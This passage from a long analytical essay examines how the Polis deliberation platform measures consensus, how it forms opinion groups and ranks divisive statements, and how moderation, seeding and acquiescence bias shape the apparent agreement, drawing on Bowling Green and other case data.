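| Score of the statement in eleventh place | 0.64 | 0.09 |
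| Statements with at least 80% agreement in both groups | 90 | 10 |
| Average gap between the groups' agreement rates | 8 points | 72 points |
| Chance that one random person from each group votes the same way on a random statement | 65% | 25% |

A press release could include the eleventh-place score in one extra line. The last row is probably the most useful, because it counts a shared rejection as agreement, which Polis's score does not. But these figures still depend on what people chose to write. For example, if people in the second city had submitted another fifty popular statements about parking, the city would look more united even though no one had changed their mind.

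Gelauff looked at 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author and found that 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. That may make real conversations seem closer to the first city, but a statement can meet this standard even when one group strongly opposes it. If Group A made up 60% of the second city, every statement that Group A backed by 90 to 10 and Group B opposed by the same margin would have 58% agreement overall.

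### How much of the list could be luck

The agreement rates in the two cities were exact. In a real exercise, each statement gets a limited number of votes, so some statements rank highly because they happened to be shown to people who liked them.

Suppose that true agreement is 60% for every statement in both groups, and that each group casts ten votes on each statement. The chance that at least eight of a group's ten votes on a statement are agrees is about 17%, and the chance that this happens in both groups is 0.167 × 0.167, or 2.8%. In a pool of 200 statements, five or six on average would therefore show at least 80% agreement in both groups by luck. The convener could publish them as the city's common ground even though no statement was more popular than any other. If new people voted on them, agreement would fall to around 60%.

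With 40 votes per group, the problem almost disappears. A statement's chance of reaching 80% is about 0.6% in one group and roughly 1 in 27,000 in both, so it is very unlikely that any of the 200 statements would reach 80% in both.

The median conversation in Gelauff's data has 79 votes per statement, or about 40 per group if two groups are equal in size. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a typical list of statements with high agreement. It matters more in small conversations, for statements submitted late, and when one group is much smaller than the other.

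Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, in *Polis 2.0*, describe an exercise on AI in which more than 1,000 Americans cast 87,317 votes on roughly 1,150 statements, or about 76 votes per statement. Polis found one group of 773 people and another of 273, so if both groups voted at the same rate, only about 20 of the 76 votes came from the smaller one. A statement that the larger group strongly supported but only 60% of the smaller group would accept would have about a one in twenty chance of showing at least 80% agreement in the smaller group. With this many statements, a few could easily reach that level by chance.

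Collecting more votes, or checking the ranking against votes that weren't used to produce it, would catch these. Neither would help with the two cities, because their top tens didn't match by luck and would still be identical with a million votes on every statement.

### What drops off the list

A list of top-ranked statements most obviously leaves out conflicts of value. In 2018, 2,026 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss how to improve their city and the surrounding county. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*, from the American Assembly at Columbia University, mentions immigration and LGBTQ rights as divisive issues. A speaker in a transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, counted five issues that would each split the town roughly in half.

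None of this appears in the top ten that Connor compiled from the same exercise by comparing agrees with disagrees. Five of the ten statements ask for better or cheaper cable and internet service, and two are about traffic. The list also covers fewer topics than its length suggests, because one popular complaint can fill half of it in slightly different words.

A list of top-ranked statements can hide a trade-off even when both sides of it are popular. Bowling Green held a second, larger Polis exercise in 2025. Woodruff and Carlson's PBS report, *How a Kentucky community is using AI to help people*, includes interviews with a resident who wanted more affordable housing and a dairy farmer who was watching new housing take over productive land. Many voters could agree both that the county needs more homes and that it should protect its farms. A statement that exposed the conflict, perhaps "The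 county should allow new homes on farmland", would probably divide voters and rank lower.

Polis votes don't show how much people care, either. Small and colleagues concede that Polis is not very good at ranking priorities, and in 2021 they planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them. The *Polis 2.0* exercise helps by reporting which topics participants considered most important, but a list ranked by agreement alone omits this information.

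That is a particular problem for matters vital to a minority. Suppose one resident in ten in each group uses a screen reader and agrees that the city's chatbot must work with one. Half of the other residents also agree, and half pass because they know nothing about screen readers. Agreement is then 55% in each group and the score is about 0.30, well below the top of most lists, although nobody objects. Any statement that many people pass on loses score in the same way. Statements that every group rejects score even lower, as the advertising example showed.

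Conveners remove some statements before Polis ranks the rest. Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that conveners had rejected, after at least ten other participants had voted on them, with accepted statements from the same conversations that had as many votes. Agreement with the rejected statements was about 9 percentage points lower, mostly because participants passed on them more often. Disagreement was not clearly higher. This is consistent with conveners removing statements that are confusing or irrelevant rather than ones people oppose. Even so, it leaves fewer of the less popular statements for Polis to rank.

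### What "divisive" measures

The chart headed "How divisive was the conversation?" orders statements using the opinion map, not by how evenly people split on them, although it is where a reader would naturally look for the missing conflicts.

Polis uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which participants' votes differ most, and these become the axes of its opinion map. Each statement has a weight on each axis, which determines how far a vote on it moves a participant along that axis. Small and colleagues define a statement's "extremity" as the distance from the centre of the map to an imaginary participant who agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. A statement with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 has an extremity of 0.5, by Pythagoras's theorem. The chart orders statements by extremity.

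It is easier to see what this does in a simple case. Suppose that everyone votes agree or disagree on everything, that there are two groups of equal size, and that the map has one axis, which does nothing except separate them. Extremity is then proportional to the gap between the groups' agreement rates:

| Agree in A | Agree in B | Overall agreement | Gap between groups | Variance of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
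| 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | 20 points | 0.36 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1.00 |

The last statement would land at the "consensus" end of the chart, although half of all participants reject it. The middle one would count as more divisive, although 90% reject it. The measure is working as intended in both cases. The developers chose it because it is good at finding statements that explain the map, but "divisive" is a bad name for what it measures.

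Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which makes people who never saw a statement look as though they don't differ on it. If only a quarter of participants have voted on a contentious statement, and the rest of the map stays the same, its extremity will be about a quarter of what it would be if everyone had voted. A bitter dispute that began late in the conversation could therefore appear near the consensus end because few people had seen the statement.

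The developer who answered phoqui said Polis might switch to the variance of the votes, which is easier to explain. Variance is highest when participants split evenly, but it can't distinguish a dispute between the groups from one that splits each group evenly, as the first and last rows of the table show. A convener who wants to know what divides the groups would do better to list the statements on which the groups' agreement rates differ most.

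### In defence of the list

The agreement at the top of a list is still real. In Bowling Green's 2018 exercise, 656 people agreed that the city should consider the effect on traffic of any new development, and 20 disagreed. That margin is too large to be luck, and sorting the statements afterwards didn't change anyone's vote.

The exact order is less reliable. The first two statements on Connor's list received only 147 agree or disagree votes each, compared with 676 for the third, and less than three percentage points separate first place from tenth. A few more votes could easily have changed the order, though all ten statements would still have been very popular.

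The top-ranked statements weren't all bland, either. Participants agreed by 143 to 4 that developers who benefit financially were "calling the shots", and by 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it. A council could act on the second statement, which some of its members might have disliked. Dismissing the list because a ranking produced it would mean ignoring something residents had told their officials fairly clearly.

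Polis's full report also lists the divisive statements. After the 2025 exercise, the strategy firm Innovation Engine published the whole data set alongside its report, *We Asked. You answered*, and let readers sort the ideas by agreement rate.

Anyone with the data can also summarize it differently. *Improving Bowling Green / Warren County*, a web page built from the 896 comments in the 2018 exercise, lets readers compare the statements selected by eleven voting rules. One rule, Chamberlin–Courant, is designed to give as many people as possible at least one statement they like, so it may select a statement that only an otherwise neglected minority supports. The page also gives the share of participants who approve of at least one selected statement, and how many of the selected statements each person approves of. A convener could add both figures to an ordinary consensus list to show readers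 whether some participants approved of few or none of the statements.

### From a list to a town

The overstatement usually comes from how someone describes the list. It is fair to report that "these ten statements had wide support," but saying "the town agrees" extends the claim to other statements, including ones nobody wrote, and to people who didn't take part.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* describes residents using Polis in 2018 to understand "their collective will" and then holding officials to it, although it reports that about 3% of the population took part.

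The organisers made a better argument in Bowling Green Daily News' *Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues* (2018), where they pointed to the full set of 609 statements and the small number of issues with big divides. If that's right, Bowling Green was not like the second city. But Joe Karaganis of the American Assembly then concluded that "there's a common sense of community", and suggested that politicians focus on the topics with the most agreement. Counting statements gives each one the same weight, but residents might care more about immigration than traffic even if five statements were about immigration and fifty were about traffic.

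Press coverage of the 2025 exercise, in which 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, went further. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reported that 2,370 ideas had at least 80% agreement, and said that residents "agree on almost everything". But *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, by Jigsaw, the Google unit whose AI tool summarised the results, puts the total number of ideas at 3,940, so the 2,370 are 60% of them. The other 1,570 fell short of 80% agreement, and the count doesn't show by how much.

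The 80% is also a share of the people who voted on an idea, not of everyone who took part. The average idea received about 263 votes, from only around one in thirty participants.

Woodruff and Carlson were more careful, reporting 80% agreement on "over half the proposals" and noting that some of the priorities were in tension. But they still called the result a reminder to many residents that people "aren't as divided as they might seem". A count of popular proposals is weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true of Bowling Green.

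Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, made a narrower claim in the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* He saw "a lot of consensus on some of the larger scale ideas", such as riverfront redevelopment, which had more than 80% support. Readers can check that claim against the votes, and it doesn't cover the ideas he left out.

Kroner Dale and colleagues also mostly avoid overstating agreement. Their slides first describe how the two groups differed. The larger group wanted many kinds of AI regulation, while the smaller one was more optimistic about AI and somewhat more worried about government overreach. They then report that the groups shared many views, and they disclose that their sample had slightly too many Democrats and too few people aged 18 to 24. They are less cautious in a later slide, which combines several views about jobs into a "consensus statement" that begins "We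 agree".

Gizmodo also headed part of its article "Agreement Beyond Party Lines". The votes can't support this, because the 2025 exercise stored no demographic data. While it was running, someone involved in outreach told the Bowling Green Daily News, in *BG 2050*, that this made it difficult to know who was taking part. If a group such as Democrats, Republicans, renters or farmers made up a fifth of the people voting on an idea, all of them could have rejected it and it could still have reached 80% agreement.

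## Agreement across which groups?

The argument's second premise is that the opinion groups are artefacts of the software's calculation. If so, agreement between them might mean very little.

### From votes to a map

Once Polis has filled the blanks with averages, each resident in the council's exercise has a row of 50 numbers. Principal component analysis reduces each row to two numbers, which give the resident's position on the opinion map.

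On the first axis, the statements about medical questions and about answering any lawful question would probably get large weights with opposite signs, because people who accept one tend to reject the other. The second axis captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Two axes can leave out much of the variation in votes. In the Uber consultation, Small and colleagues report that the first axis captured 22% of it and the second 6.2%. The remaining 72% or so had no influence on the groups. Much of it was probably noise from individual differences, but a smaller disagreement about a separate subject would also have been part of it.

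People who vote on few statements have mostly average values in their rows, so they land near the centre of the map whatever they think. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's position by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. With 50 statements, someone who voted on 20 ends up 1.6 times as far from the centre, and someone who voted on ten ends up 2.2 times as far. Small and colleagues call this treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc". They also found that the software counted rejected statements as ones everybody had voted on, a bug that weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

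### From the map to groups

Polis draws the groups on this map with a method called k-means, where k is the number of groups. For two groups, the software starts with two points on the map and assigns each resident to the nearer one. It then moves each point to the average position of its residents, reassigns anyone now closer to the other point, and repeats these steps until nobody changes group. To save computing time, Polis first combines participants into 100 small clusters, then groups those.

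The software tries two, three, four and five groups and compares the results by their silhouette scores. Each resident's score is calculated from their average distance to the other members of their own group (a) and their average distance to the members of the nearest other group (b). The score is b minus a, divided by the larger of the two. Someone who is on average 1 unit from their own group and 4 units from the nearest other group scores 0.75, and someone equally far from both scores zero. Polis favours the number of groups with the highest average score. Since b requires a second group, the silhouette score can't test whether all the residents belong in a single group.

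The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* page says there is no one "right way" to find the groups. It describes k-means as "very limited in the kinds of patterns it can find", but predictable and easy to interpret.

### A crowd with no camps

Suppose the residents are spread evenly along a line from very cautious to very permissive. With two groups, k-means cuts the line in the middle, so two people who agree on almost everything can land on opposite sides. The average silhouette score is 0.63 for two groups, 0.59 for three, 0.57 for four and 0.56 for five, so the software would choose two. The council could then describe a cautious group and a permissive group. The descriptions would be right on average, but the only boundary between the groups would be the one the software drew.

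A convener can check whether two clusters are real camps. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that agreement inside each real camp should be much higher than agreement in the whole electorate. It tests three polarization indices, all of which give 1 for two equal parties that vote in exactly opposite ways. For voters who toss a coin over each candidate, the indices give 0.05, 0.07 and 0.18. But two parties whose members' votes contain a lot of random noise score only about 0.2, so a low value doesn't prove that there is no divide. The indices also assume that everyone has voted on everything, which is rarely true in Polis.

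Drawing a boundary where none exists doesn't by itself inflate agreement. If 80% of the evenly spread crowd accept a statement and acceptance is unrelated to caution, then 80% of each half accept it, and the product of the two rates is 0.64. If cautious residents like it more, the rates might be 95% and 65%, and the product falls slightly, to 0.62. The false boundary does make the agreement sound more impressive, because acceptance by "both camps" is an achievement only if there were two camps to begin with.

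### Divides that nobody wrote about

A more serious problem is that the software uses votes on the same statements both to form the groups and to measure each statement's popularity across them. Suppose some residents worry that the city will pass chat records to the police. If nobody writes a statement about the police, these residents cannot vote differently from their neighbours on that issue, and the software has no votes on it from which to identify them as a group.

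A single statement usually wouldn't be enough either. Principal component analysis favours divides that show up in many statements, so if fifteen statements concern how cautious the chatbot should be and one concerns the police, the map will mostly show differences over caution. Near-duplicate statements add to this effect, because six versions of one complaint have about six times the weight of one.

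This matters because only a group can veto a statement. In an earlier example, 40 people objected to a statement, 20 in each group of 100, and its score was still 0.63. If the software had put those 40 in a group of their own, the score would have been about 0.02. Their votes on the statement are the same in both cases, so the score depends on whether the pool contained enough other statements on which they voted differently from the other participants.

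In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) argues that a platform's picture of opinion should represent participants fairly, much as a parliament should represent a population. Researchers have done very little work on which algorithms would achieve this.

### The same votes, different groups

The same votes don't always produce the same number of groups. Gelauff took the final votes in 112 conversations and recomputed the number of groups from scratch, keeping Polis's range of two to five. The new number matched the reported one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine.

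| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed from the final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

Three-quarters of the conversations ended with two groups. This is weak evidence that most publics have two sides, because the evenly spread crowd would also have ended with two groups.

The mismatch arises because Polis updates the groups as votes come in, and starts each update from the axes and group centres of the last one. K-means can then keep an old split even when a better one exists. For example, suppose equal numbers of residents are at the four corners of a rectangle, one unit wide and two units tall. The best two groups are the top and the bottom. If later votes stretch the rectangle until it is three units wide, separating left from right would be better. But each resident is still 1.5 units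 from the centre of their old group and 2.5 from the other, so nobody changes group. A fresh start on the same votes could find the better split.

The rule that a new number of groups must come out best four times in a row adds further delay. A statement that the convener rejects halfway through can also affect later groups, because later updates start from groups it helped to shape.

Polis exports only the final state, without the times of earlier updates, so nobody can replay them. Gelauff tried to recover the exact group assignments but could not do so "in any meaningful way". Six different random starting points for the first calculation gave identical results in 97.8% of cases, so the random start doesn't explain the failure.

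Where Polis and a fresh calculation gave different numbers of groups, the fresh calculation usually gave more, and each extra group tends to lower the scores. By building on its previous groups, Polis may therefore make agreement look somewhat stronger than a fresh calculation would. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed groups are more accurate, and advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes.

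Blair and colleagues show that changing the groups can change the ranking. They calculated scores for the 371 statements in a Polis data set called BG2050 Volunteers. With Polis's own groups, their scores matched the official ones almost perfectly. They then used their own version of Polis's method to regroup the same participants, leaving the votes unchanged. The two rankings were similar, but about one pair of statements in nine swapped order, and at least one statement's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

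So the second premise is partly right. The groups' boundaries depend on the software's history as well as on people's opinions, and a statement may rank near the top because of where those boundaries fall. But most of the ranking stays the same under a different grouping, and a statement that nearly everyone accepts will rank high under any grouping with reasonably large groups.

### A centrist in eleventh place

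Blair and colleagues also tested the method on approval votes from two French presidential elections, where voters could approve as many candidates as they liked. These data are complete, so missing votes can't explain any odd results. The 2007 data cover 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47% approval, and his supporters came from across the political range. The Polis score ranked him 11th, and its top-ranked candidate had less approval and more concentrated support. Both alternative scores that Blair and colleagues propose ranked Bayrou first.

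They blame the particular clusters that k-means found. About half the voters approved of Bayrou, so they were almost as divided over him as possible, and votes on him probably helped determine the groups. If one group consisted largely of people who didn't approve of him, its low approval rate would have pulled down the whole product.

This is a striking failure, but the grouping hid broad support, whereas critics of Polis allege that it invents it. One candidate among 12 also influences the map much more than one statement among 128. The result didn't recur in the 2002 data, which covered 2,597 voters and 16 candidates. There the Polis score ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with 30% approval, and Bayrou second. One of the alternatives also ranked Chevènement first, while the other ranked Lionel Jospin first, who had higher approval (40%) but less varied supporters.

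### Averaging over every statement

The alternatives don't rely on a single set of groups. To score a statement, Blair and colleagues take another statement from the pool and divide participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. They measure how well the first statement does in both groups, then repeat the process with every other statement and average the results.

They offer two ways of measuring success on each split. Let w be the share of participants who approve of the other statement, r the approval rate of the statement being scored among those people, and s its approval rate among everyone else. The first measure, pairwise disagreement, is the score they proposed for the groups of 70 and 30, written for any split:

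4 × w × (1 − w) × r × s

Averaged over all the splits, the score is higher when there are more pairs of people who approve of the statement, and when the two people in each pair disagree on a larger share of all statements.

The second measure is the p-mean:

(w × r^p + (1 − w) × s^p)^(1/p)

The number p, which can be at most 1, sets how much weight the less supportive side gets. When p is 1, the result is overall approval. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lower of the two rates, which is the max-min rule applied to each split. Blair and colleagues mostly use this extreme version. They offer two measures because an even spread of support can mean equal numbers of supporters on each side or equal rates of support.

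Their smallest example has six voters and two statements:

| Voter | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves | Approves |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Approve | Don't approve |
| 5 | Doesn't approve | Approves |
| 6 | Doesn't approve | Doesn't approve |

Scoring the first statement means splitting the voters by whether they approve of the second. Voters 1 and 5 approve of the second statement, and one of them approves of the first, so r is 1/2. Three of the other four voters approve of the first, so s is 3/4. Scoring the second statement means splitting the voters by whether they approve of the first.

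| | Approval among those who approve of the other statement | Approval among the rest | Pairwise disagreement | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second statement | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The first statement wins on both measures. Counting pairs gives the same result: three pairs of the first statement's supporters disagree about the second (voter 1 with each of voters 2, 3 and 4), while only one pair of the second statement's supporters disagrees about the first. With p at −1, a milder setting, the first statement's p-mean would be 0.64, close to its overall approval of 0.67. The formal definition also includes each statement's split of its own voters in the average. That split scores zero on both measures, so the final scores are half of those in the table.

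When Blair and colleagues applied both measures to the Seattle minimum-wage conversation, each method put a different statement first:

| Method | Top statement, in summary | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| Polis score | Customers will have to pay more and may cut back | 59% |
| p-mean | No business should be able to pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
| Pairwise disagreement | The new wage is an imperfect but good start on income inequality | 72% |

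A convener could use these to announce three rather different results. The statement that the p-mean ranks first had more supporters than the one the Polis score ranks first, and its supporters disagreed more among themselves, so it is hard to defend putting the Polis score's statement first. Beyond that, the comparison can't show which statement is the most bridging, because people had cast only 15.7% of the possible votes and there is no correct answer to check against.

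In this conversation, then, moving away from fixed groups raised the approval of the top statement instead of lowering it.

### What the averages still take from the pool

Averaging over every split avoids relying on one uncertain set of group boundaries, but the splits still come from the pool of statements. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "hinges on the alternatives being a meaningful proxy" for how people differ. They expect this to hold on Polis, because contentious issues should attract more statements and moderators should remove irrelevant ones. But a contentious issue that attracts no statements produces no split.

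The method gives every statement equal weight. Blair and colleagues prove that any score satisfying three conditions must be an average of this kind. Two of the conditions are hard to object to: it mustn't matter who cast which votes, and duplicating every voter mustn't change the result. The third requires that when two sets of statements are combined, the new score is the average of the old ones, weighted by the number of statements in each set, so fifty statements about parking count fifty times as much as one about the police. Blair and colleagues suggest that people or a language model could rate how substantial each statement is, so that platitudes and off-topic statements get less weight.

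Averaging also gives a small minority little influence on the ranking. Suppose 160 of 200 people approve of a statement, and the other 40 are exactly the people who approve of a second statement, about the police. The other 48 statements in the pool of 50 are unrelated to this divide. Splitting people by the police statement separates the minority from everyone else, but if we average the lower approval rate from each split, this one split reduces the first statement's average only from 0.78 to 0.77.

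### Groups chosen in advance

The other option is to choose the groups before anyone votes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* notes that bridging methods differ in whether organisers choose the groups or software learns them from the data. Requiring agreement from both Israelis and Palestinians made sense in that project because everyone involved already knew that this was the divide to bridge. Groups chosen in advance don't depend on what people write or on the order in which votes arrive. Readers also know what the groups mean, and organisers can guarantee a particular minority a veto.

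But preset groups can hide a disagreement that Polis would have found. In the council's exercise, 84% of the cautious group and 21% of the permissive group thought the chatbot should decline medical questions. Suppose the council compares the east and west of the city instead, and each side has three cautious residents for every two permissive ones. Then 59% of each side agrees, so the max-min score rises from 21% to 59% even though the votes are the same. The council could report that a majority in both halves of the city agrees.

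Computed groups have the advantage here because k-means separates people who vote differently, so agreement between its groups is a fairly demanding test. Preset groups provide a demanding test only if their members differ on the question. Using preset groups also requires information that conveners often don't collect. Blair and colleagues left Remesh's method out of their comparison partly because none of their data sets included preset groups.

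Someone also has to decide which divides deserve attention. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open how to tell a deep political divide from a harmless one, such as that between "librarians" and "people who like fishing". They also leave open whether it is better, in a given setting, to sort people into distinct groups or to place them on a continuum, as Community Notes does.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* page points out a middle way, which is to base groups on people's answers to a few hand-picked statements instead of an algorithm. The council could decide beforehand to compare residents who want the chatbot to decline medical questions with those who don't, since that is the choice it has to make. It could also include meta-statements, Polis's term for statements about the participant rather than the issue, such as "I rent my home" or "I use a screen reader". Polis excludes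 votes on these when it computes the groups, so the council itself would have to calculate each statement's agreement rate among renters or screen-reader users.

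## Why participants' own statements tend to be agreeable

However a convener divides the participants, they can vote only on statements that somebody has written. The argument's third premise is that these tend to be statements almost anyone would accept. If so, a crowd could look united because of what its members chose to write.

### Seeds draw more disagreement

The best evidence comes from Gelauff, who searched online for Polis conversations with public voting records and found usable data for 271. Excluding conversations with fewer than 100 voters, those without a single clear voting period, and a few with doubtful data left 119 conversations and about 6.5 million votes. The records show who wrote each statement, so we can compare how strangers voted on statements from conveners and from participants.

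The earlier figure of 81.7% for statements with more agreement than disagreement barely depends on the minimum of ten votes from people other than the author. It is 80.2% with a minimum of one vote and 83.6% with a minimum of fifty. The breakdown by author mostly uses a minimum of seven outside votes, and counts the statements that won majority agreement:

| Who wrote the statement | Share with majority agreement |
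|---|---|
| Convener, before voting opened | 70.1% |
| Convener, during the conversation | 81.6% |
| Participant (accepted statements only) | 84.2% |

Disagreement made up 29.4% of the votes on opening seeds but only 17.0% of those on participants' statements. The result for opening seeds is fairly stable, since agreement with them averaged 70.7% across conversations. The result for seeds added later is less stable because one conversation supplied half of them. Agreement with these later seeds is 77.1% without that conversation, and 75.6% if every conversation counts equally.

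So participants' statements really are more agreeable than the ones conveners start with. There are several possible reasons, and each predicts something that researchers could check:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Participants write what they expect others to welcome | People who can't see the results should write less agreeable statements |
| Participants imitate the seeds | Contentious seeds should lead to contentious statements, and mild seeds to mild ones |
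| Conveners write seeds to find disagreement | Seeds that don't come in opposing pairs should do about as well as participants' statements |
| Moderators remove unwelcome statements | Rejected statements should draw much more disagreement than accepted ones |
| People tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them | Agreement with a statement and with its exact opposite should add up to more than 100% |

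Vote routing is another possible cause, because it favours statements that are already doing well. Gelauff doesn't think the cause can be determined from these data, but they make some explanations more plausible than others.

### Five opposing pairs would be enough

When a convener follows Polis's advice to seed both sides of an issue, the pool includes statements that conflict. For example, "The council's chatbot should decline medical questions" and "The council's chatbot should answer medical questions" can't both get a majority if voters are consistent.

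A few such pairs would be enough to produce the gap. Suppose a convener writes the median 23 opening seeds, ten of which form five opposing pairs, and the other 13 do exactly as well as participants' statements. About 11 of the 13 then win a majority, along with one from each pair, for a total of 16 out of 23, or 69%. If 10% of the votes on the paired seeds are passes, the other 90% divide equally between agreement and disagreement across each pair, and disagreement over all 23 seeds is about 29%. Both figures are very close to the real ones.

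Balanced seeding could therefore explain the whole gap, but this doesn't show that it does. To find out, somebody would have to read the 2,805 opening seeds behind the 70.1% and mark which ones have an opposite. The explanation does fit how at least one experienced facilitator works. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* describes the facilitator's job as dividing and spelling out positions while the crowd looks for alignment.

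The seeds that conveners add later also support this. In 61% of conversations, the convener wrote more statements after voting had begun, typically nine, and participants liked these better than the opening seeds, so conveners can evidently write agreeable statements. By then they had seen how people voted, and they may have been filling gaps or trying out compromises rather than marking out the two sides.

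Some of the later seeds are participants' own ideas in new words. Conveners can't edit a statement, so to correct one they have to reject it and submit a replacement. Gelauff found that 9.8% of later seeds nearly duplicated a participant's earlier statement, while only 0.2% nearly duplicated one that a participant wrote afterwards. This difference is strong evidence of rewriting, but the rewriting is too rare to explain the high agreement. If the near-duplicates did as well as other participants' statements, removing them would lower the 81.6% only to about 81.3%.

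*Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes a different kind of survey, run on All Our Ideas, a website where people see two ideas at a time and choose the one they prefer. The New York City mayor's office used it to collect suggestions for a greener city. The office started with 25 ideas of its own and accepted 244 of the 464 that residents submitted. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a similar survey on education, starting with 60 ideas and accepting 231 of 534 submissions.

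In both surveys, participants' ideas scored lower on average than the organisers' ideas, the reverse of the pattern on Polis, even though moderators had discarded about half of what participants submitted. The organisers were presumably proposing things they might do rather than representing both sides of a dispute, which would fit the explanation about conveners' motives. But the format also differs from that of Polis, because the scores measure priorities, not agreement, and an idea that everyone likes can lose to one that everyone likes more.

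Participants nevertheless supplied eight of New York's ten highest-scoring ideas and seven of the OECD's. Salganik and Levy attribute this to the number of ideas participants submitted and to the wider variation in those ideas' scores. The number alone would nearly account for the result, since participants wrote 91% of the ideas in New York's final pool and 81% of those in the OECD's. Participants also write most of the statements in a Polis pool, so they would fill most of its consensus list even if their statements were no more agreeable than the seeds.

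### Writing something others can accept

Gelauff suggests that participants may feel pressure from all the agreeable statements they see, and phrase their own so that the majority can accept them. The opinion map may add to this pressure if the convener shows it during voting. Small and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that no study had measured how display settings affect behaviour. A convener could test the map's effect by hiding it from a random half of the participants and comparing what the two halves write.

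Imitation is a poor explanation for the gap, because participants who copied the seeds closely would write statements as contentious as the seeds. Imitation probably does influence which subjects participants raise. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, people are much more likely to mention an idea in their own words if an earlier multiple-choice question has raised it. Similarly, most Polis participants vote on other people's statements before they write anything. The facilitator's notes compare seeds to chalk lines on a playing field, which signal what people may say, and recommend leaving obvious gaps for participants to fill.

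If the council's seed statements were all about tone and accuracy, residents might never mention the police, even if none of them was trying to be agreeable. Giving different seeds to two random groups of residents would show how much the seeds affect what residents write.

According to the same notes, agreeable statements can also come about when a participant passes on a statement because it mixes good and bad or is too strongly worded, then writes a version they fully support. A resident who can't accept "The chatbot should decline medical questions" might write "The chatbot should tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance". Both of the council's groups would probably accept that version.

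Something similar seems to have happened in the Uber consultation. Small and colleagues single out a statement that the government should respond to Uber and also improve its supervision of taxis, so that taxi passengers and drivers enjoy the same quality of service. The statement offered something to each side and won broad support. Statements like this make the pool more agreeable, but the agreement is hardly manufactured, since much of the purpose of a consultation is to find wording that opponents can both accept. The convener's only mistake would be to treat the improved version as proof that the original dispute had ended.

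### What moderators take out

Moderators have plenty of opportunity to shape the pool of statements. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could sort by type, participants submitted 37,366 statements. Conveners accepted 38% of them, rejected 45% and left the rest undecided. Large conversations account for many of the rejections. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations where most people could get through all the statements, and 30% in more open-ended ones.

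Even so, moderators don't seem to have been mainly removing dissent. In Gelauff's comparison of 1,212 rejected statements with similar accepted ones, the rejected statements got 9.3 points less agreement, mostly because people passed on them more often. Passes were 6.7 points higher, while disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.0 points lower to 6.4 points higher.

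If conveners had accepted every statement they rejected, those statements would make up about 54% of the participants' pool. If they drew 2.6 percentage points more disagreement than the accepted ones, then by a rough estimate, overall disagreement with participants' statements would rise from 17.0% to about 18.4%, still far below the 29.4% for opening seeds. The rejected statements would have to draw about 40% disagreement to close the gap.

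That is possible, because the 1,212 statements are only about 7% of those that conveners rejected, and all of them were visible long enough to collect ten votes. Under strict moderation, other participants may never see the most hostile statements. The only way to find out how people would have voted on those is to show them to a new sample.

Moderation can also make a pool of statements less agreeable. In the Uber consultation, the moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repeated others in different words. People probably submit popular ideas most often, so removing duplicates would tend to reduce the number of popular statements. Small and colleagues accept that moderation can introduce bias, and say that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators" who avoid it.

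### The pull of "agree"

Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with a statement almost regardless of its content, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Pew Research Center therefore prefers to ask people to choose between two opposing statements rather than whether they agree with one. Polis uses only the agree-disagree format, but it has no interviewer, and an interviewer's presence makes the bias worse.

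*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) measured the effect with pairs of opposite claims. Respondents saw, at random, either "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or the same claim with "DID NOT". If people respond only to the content, the share who believe in the endorsement should be the same for both versions. In August 2025, belief in claims like this was about 12 points higher with the affirmative wording among 2,193 people on a cheap online panel. Among 3,036 people on a better panel, the difference was about 5 points. Cruz and colleagues attribute the larger figure to inattentive and fraudulent respondents.

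If the pull towards agreement is equally strong for both wordings, it inflates agreement with each by half the difference, or about 2.5 points on the better panel and 6 on the cheaper one. If a Polis statement has 80% agreement in each of two groups, correcting for 2.5 points of inflation in each group would lower its score from 0.64 to 0.60, and correcting for 6 points would lower it to about 0.55. Acquiescence of this size could give a majority to a statement with 48% real support, but not to one with 35%.

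These figures may not apply to Polis. The claims were factual, and people could only guess at many of them, whereas most Polis statements are matters of opinion. Volunteers who follow a link because they care about the subject may also pay more attention than paid survey respondents. But Polis's pass button may not protect against wording effects, because on the better panel the wording mattered most when people could answer "Not sure".

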